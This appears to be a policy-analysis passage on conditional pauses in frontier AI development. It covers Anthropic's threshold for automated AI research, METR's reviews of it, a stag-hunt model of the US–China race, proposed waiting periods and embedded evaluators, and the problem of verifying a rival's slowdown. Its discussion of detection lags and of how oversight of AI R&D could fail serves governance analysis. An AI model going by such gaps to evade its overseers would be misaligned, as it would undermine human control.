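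Under version 3.4, Anthropic meets the threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It also meets the threshold if it observes or expects AI progress at double the rate it would see without significant help from AI, and double the fastest sustained rate it has seen without such help. In the second case, automation must plausibly account for much of the increase, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even faster progress.

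The evidence was hard to read:

- In August Anthropic reported that its leading indicators showed an acceleration of less than a factor of 2.
- On 1 September, in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it judged that the model's contribution to the pace of its research was "in line with current trends".
- On 5 November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

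Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, adds that METR calculated that the figures in Anthropic's private report implied an acceleration of 1.97 times. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking the company had not crossed the threshold by mid-July. Outsiders cannot settle the matter because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it did this because the information could help other developers go faster.

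On 10 November, Anthropic announced in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. It said it had based this judgment on its overall rate of progress and what it expected of future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. Zinner found no separate announcement. An earlier version of the filing had warned investors that Anthropic might notice a significant acceleration only after it had occurred. On 2 November, the company added that this had already happened.

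If Anthropic did cross the threshold in mid-July, it took almost four months to say so. In that time, effective computing would have doubled once at the ninefold yearly rate in Anthropic's example, and twice if the pace of progress had doubled. Those months covered only detection, and deciding what to do and then stopping would have taken more time. Judging by expected progress should help, since it lets a company act before the evidence is complete, but outsiders then have to trust forecasts they cannot see.

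Meeting the threshold did not require Anthropic to stop. Its plan for this stage includes more security research, closer monitoring of its AI development and further public reports. Amodei (2026) still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* on 30 November, but he wrote that AI had reached a point where developers needed to slow down enough to proceed safely.

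Anthropic had also postponed the start of training for its next model from November to January at the earliest. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that Amodei denied that any incident had prompted the delay. He said the delay gave the company time to improve the model's safeguards and would continue if progress by January was unsatisfactory. He also said staff had already found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in internal systems. This is better evidence for a later slowdown than the summer pauses, because Anthropic acted before anything went wrong. But Amodei used his judgement to decide on the delay, and did not say that it resulted from meeting the threshold.

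He also announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve later ones, though he had recommended 60 to 90 days for the industry. METR's study of acceleration at Anthropic took 11 weeks. Testing one model is a smaller job, but two weeks still seems too short to learn much about a model's effect on research.

### Setting the trigger low

Defenders of conditional pauses answer the timing objection by saying that companies can set triggers well below the danger level and revise them as they learn. Anthropic's experience supports this. In May 2025 it applied stronger safeguards without waiting for proof that its models could help someone make a weapon, and it later described the safeguards as feasible at a reasonable cost.

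The record of revisions is less encouraging. Some changes corrected real mistakes, and a company that never revised its thresholds would be stuck with guesses from 2023. But Anthropic removed the fixed buffer and stopped treating self-copying as an automatic trigger. In May 2025, while introducing the third level of safeguards, it also narrowed the security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. It argued that, at that level, model theft by a few employees added less to the risks than many people getting past a model's safeguards. Each change may be sensible, but the company burdened by a trigger also decides when to relax it.

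A lower trigger for automated research would probably have helped in 2026. If Anthropic had set it at 1.3 times the normal pace instead of double, METR's main estimate would have been well above it, and the estimate of 1.4 that included other companies' models would also have exceeded it. Only the lowest estimates would have left any doubt. But a lower trigger might also have caused a false alarm in 2025, when research sped up for reasons that Anthropic was fairly confident were mainly not AI. Anthropic's policy already suggests that it may be sensible to add earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds with less demanding safeguards, but version 3.4 does not define any for automated research.

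What a company must do when it reaches a trigger may matter more than how low the trigger is set. In 2025, Anthropic acted early when that meant adding manageable safeguards. By the time it announced that it had met the threshold for automated research, it had already removed the requirement to halt. This gives some reason to think that a company will act on an uncertain warning when the response is easy to carry out, but the record includes no case of a company halting because it reached a preset threshold.

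## Whether competing companies and countries would slow together

Even if a developer recognises the danger in time, its rivals may carry on. Anthropic's June 2026 report *When AI builds itself* examined how much of the company's own research was already being done by AI. It argued that one company could pause immediately, but that this would mainly change who was in the lead.

### Burning a lead

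A developer that is well ahead can slow down without falling behind. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but wrote in a personal capacity in 2026, points out that it can do so only for as long as its lead lasts. If all developers race to gain a lead so they can slow down for safety later, none of them may end up with much of a lead.

David Sacks put the American lead over China at six to nine months. Even that lead would be hard to use for a slowdown, because several competing companies share it. If the leading company stopped for six months while another American company was two months behind, the second company would pass it after two months. Using the whole national lead therefore requires an agreement between American companies, or a law.

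The lead is also short compared with the time safety research may need. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two. Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks making the risk very small would take many years, more than any lead could cover.

### Why the race may be a stag hunt

People often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, as Axios did in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by pressing on, whatever the other does, so both press on even though both would prefer that both stop. Carlsmith thinks this comparison may make the problem look harder than it is.

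He imagines two countries, yours and a rival, that could rush to build superintelligence. If yours builds it and the rival does not, the chance of human extinction is 50 per cent. If the rival builds it first, the chance is 60 per cent. If neither rushes, it is 10 per cent.

Let survival in a world that your country leads be worth 1, survival in a shared order be worth $m$, and extinction be worth 0. If the rival is going slowly, rushing is worth 0.5 to you and waiting is worth $0.9m$. Waiting is better when

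$$m > \frac{0.5}{0.9} \approx 0.56$$

If a country thinks a shared world would be at least 56 per cent as good as one it leads, it should wait for as long as its rival does, even if no treaty forces it to.

The answer changes if the rival is rushing. Waiting is then worth only $0.4r$, where $r$ is the value of surviving under the rival's order. Rushing gives you some chance of getting 0.5 instead. The table shows what each choice is worth to your country if $m$ is 0.75, $r$ is 0.5 and each side is equally likely to win when both rush.

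| | Rival waits | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| You wait | 0.68 | 0.20 |
| You rush | 0.50 | 0.35 |

Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Hunters can catch a stag only if they all help, and each will go after a hare if he expects the others to leave. Each side does best to wait if the other waits and to rush if the other rushes, so either pattern can last once both sides expect it. With the values in the table, your country should wait if it thinks its rival is more than about 46 per cent likely to wait. Inspections could therefore change its decision even if cheating remained possible. Pessimism can change it too, since a country that assumes its rival will rush has a reason to rush first.

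This pattern does not hold if the rival doubts the danger. Suppose it shares your country's values but puts the risk of extinction at 5 per cent if anyone rushes and zero if nobody does. If your country waits, rushing is worth 0.95 to the rival and waiting is worth 0.75. The rival also does better by rushing if your country rushes, so it will rush either way, and your country's best reply is to rush too. At even odds of winning, the rival would still prefer an agreement to a race, but it would cheat unless somebody enforced the agreement. If it put its chance of winning above about 58 per cent, it would prefer the race.

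Both the American and Chinese governments have sounded unconvinced of the danger. Trump has dismissed it. White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, accused American companies of "fearmongering" in September and said that China had no plans to slow. But China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, has warned that AI could threaten the Communist Party. Carlsmith notes that a country unconvinced by the extinction argument might still accept limits to prevent bioterrorism or to stop a rival from gaining military supremacy.

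### Whether agreement gets harder as AI improves

A later slowdown depends on rivals agreeing to slow down once models are close to dangerous capabilities. Some supporters of an immediate pause think an agreement would be hardest to get at that point.

Their first reason is money. A model that can do most of a skilled worker's job is worth far more than a chatbot, so companies will lobby harder to keep improving it. Axios reported in July that roughly 40 per cent of the stock market was already tied to AI. Anthropic has had public shareholders since November. A company that plans to use up its lead by slowing down at the last minute must accept that it will lose profit to avoid a catastrophe that might not happen, and people under that pressure may persuade themselves that the catastrophe is unlikely.

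They also expect hidden research to become easier. AI that can speed up safety research can also speed up capabilities research, perhaps by more, because progress in capabilities is easier to measure. Work that once needed a team of specialists might need one person with a strong model. Carlsmith cites a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's computing power would need a little over two years to catch up with a leader who had stopped. If AI assistance cut the halving time to four months, catching up would take about 13 months. Carlsmith expects progress to slow during a pause, when researchers would have less computing power for experiments. An early pause would also leave secret projects with weaker AI assistants.

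The main counterargument is that political will to slow down may grow faster than the obstacles. Many people already dislike AI, and they will probably dislike it more if it takes their jobs. Public anger over mass unemployment could outweigh even heavy lobbying. But it may come too late. The AI Futures Project, the group Lifland writes for, expects AI to fully automate AI research before it can do nearly all white-collar jobs. If so, the largest job losses would come after a later slowdown was supposed to start.

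The race model allows for both effects. If the prize for winning grows until a shared order is worth only half as much to a country as leading ($m = 0.5$), waiting is worth 0.45 against a slow rival and rushing is worth 0.5, so the country rushes. But if new evidence convinces it that rushing carries a 70 per cent risk, it should wait whenever $m$ is above 0.33.

In 2026, both the evidence of AI's dangers and the rewards for developing it grew. Company leaders now ask for a slowdown, which gives some support for waiting to slow down later instead of pausing now, but they have given up much less than they have asked for.

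### What companies asked for in 2026

In its June report, Anthropic argued that the world would benefit from being able to slow or pause frontier development. It expected to slow or pause if the other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. A sensible player in a stag hunt would make this offer, but it requires nothing of Anthropic until somebody builds the means of verification. Outlook Business reported the AI researcher Gary Marcus's view that Anthropic was promoting an option it did not plan to take, with its stock market listing in mind.

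Four days later, OpenAI's Altman and Pachocki (2026) called in *Built for broad benefit* for an international organisation that could coordinate action, "including slowing frontier development when needed". They also listed building an automated AI researcher among the company's three main goals, partly because they thought alignment research would need its help.

On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacked the tools to pace progress deliberately. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

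The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said those he had spoken to were concerned about how AI was advancing but did not want a pause (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz thought so many people had signed because the letter separated preparation from action, so they did not have to agree that the time to act had come. Karnofsky had hoped that conditional pauses would build a coalition in the same way. But the signatories have not agreed on any condition that would make them act.

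In September, a letter posted on a New York State Assembly page (2026) urged frontier labs to negotiate a pacing framework immediately and let third parties verify it.

### Amodei's three steps and proposed law

Amodei set out a plan the same month, with three steps that need not happen in strict order:

1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, continuing access like that of an employee. The evaluators check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models.
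2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei said that some of this would be legally difficult without government support.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to do the same. Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, supported the plan, though Hassabis thought parts needed more work.

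In November Amodei proposed a US law that would require companies to assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test the models, and every frontier company would have to host embedded evaluators. The government could block a release, an internal deployment or a training run that posed an unacceptable risk. Amodei also favours blocking models that reach certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match. This would require all of Anthropic's American competitors to follow the conditional pause that Anthropic dropped from its own policy.

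The law would also require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build later ones, and an agency could extend it. Anthropic describes its own 14-day wait as an experiment.

A waiting period would probably have a modest effect. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027 and applying to every improvement, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. A 14-day wait would delay it by about two weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The delays are short because researchers would keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly weaker. Both estimates come from versions of the same AI Futures Project model, so they are not independent. But if they are even roughly right, a waiting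 period would provide only a fraction of the year or two that Amodei wants.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) had compared the September plan to driving towards a cliff hidden in fog and slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour. After reading about the 14 days, he changed the 50 to 85.

### What is binding

No measure in the table below legally limits how fast an American company may develop AI.

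| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Effect on pace |
|---|---|---|
| Federal review of models before release | Voluntary, terms unpublished | Unknown |
| Embedded evaluators | Voluntary: Anthropic has started, OpenAI has promised to | None directly, but they could check a limit |
| 14-day wait | Voluntary, Anthropic only | Small |
| 60 to 90-day wait for all companies | Proposed | Moderate |
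| Government power to block dangerous training | Proposed | Could be large |
| US–China incident hotline | White House has taken steps to set it up | None directly |

The US government has already used binding powers to restrict finished models. Nolan reports that Anthropic suspended access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that officials forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. These interventions show that Washington can act quickly against a leading company, but they restricted who could use the models and did not stop either company from training new ones.

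The voluntary review came from an executive order of 2 June. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that officials would not say what the framework contained or who had seen it. Forlini (2026) adds that only companies that might take part will know the details. Secret rules can do little to convince American or Chinese rivals that an American company has slowed down.

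The US and Chinese governments have made a small start on cooperation. In July the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* quoted an analyst who expected them to try to agree on basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model. In September, around a state visit, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could show each side that the other takes accidents seriously, but it would not commit either to slowing down.

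### Checking that a rival has slowed

Anthropic's June report explains that verification is hard because a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo, AI chips have ordinary uses, and a country that cheats could take the lead. Arms control treaties have overcome similar problems, but the necessary trust and inspection systems took decades to build.

Carlsmith is more hopeful about controlling computing power. A few companies, such as ASML and TSMC, dominate the supply chain for the most advanced chips, and large data centres use a lot of electricity. Inspectors could visit them, and chips could report their location or restrict which other chips they connect to. Research on algorithms is harder to monitor, and Carlsmith fears that the surveillance needed to rule out every secret project would itself be dangerous. He thinks a large coalition could be reasonably confident of preventing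 the most dangerous systems for at least a few years, but probably not for decades.

Pacing is also difficult because somebody has to approve each new step. Within one country, a company can reveal its secret methods to a regulator to help show that its next model is safe. An international regulator would employ people from rival countries, so the United States would expect American companies' methods to reach China, where they could help any secret project. Even enforcing the waiting period would require inspectors to know which models a company's researchers were using. Embedded evaluators might find that out at Anthropic, but China seems very unlikely to admit American evaluators.

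A complete halt would be simpler to verify than approval in stages. Carlsmith still prefers staged approval because he doubts that countries would accept or maintain a halt with no way to resume.

Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible to show China it is serious, and then try to negotiate. If China insisted on racing, American companies would resume, going as slowly as they could without losing the race. In a stag hunt, where each side prefers to cooperate if the other will, pausing first is a sensible way to win a rival's trust, though a failed attempt would use up some of the lead. Amodei wants to negotiate while keeping export controls. Those controls make it safer for the United States to slow down, but Chinese leaders may suspect that an agreement is meant to keep China in second place.

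### Who should set the pace

Sacks responded to Anthropic's June report with "you want the government to save us from... you". In December, Axios reported that he had called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company was trying to shape regulation for its own benefit.

The race model partly answers the first charge. A company that would prefer everyone to slow down, but expects its rivals to continue, may be sincere when it warns about the race while still competing. An insincere company would behave the same way, so actions that put a company at a disadvantage are better evidence of sincerity than essays. Anthropic's delay of its next model is some evidence of sincerity, although Lifland estimates that it postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

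Regulatory capture often works by burdening smaller competitors. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, says that OpenAI wants frontier rules to cover only a handful of well-resourced labs. According to passages that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei would also let states pass stricter laws, and would keep companies liable for harm even if they had followed the rules. These provisions partly answer the objection about regulatory capture, but a limit on everyone's speed could still benefit whichever company was ahead when the limit began.

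Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, thinks that company is Anthropic. He accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but objects to letting the industry design its own regulation. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors are there because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. He argues that evaluators paid a fifth as much as the staff around them will eventually apply for jobs at the company, and that if the industry's funders match those salaries, the evaluators will not be independent.

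Amodei's November proposals partly answer this objection, because the law would require evaluators and let a government agency lengthen the waiting period. METR has also shown some independence by reporting, before Anthropic announced it, that the company might have crossed its threshold for automated research. But Anthropic redacted much of the evidence, and it can withdraw METR's access until Congress passes a law.
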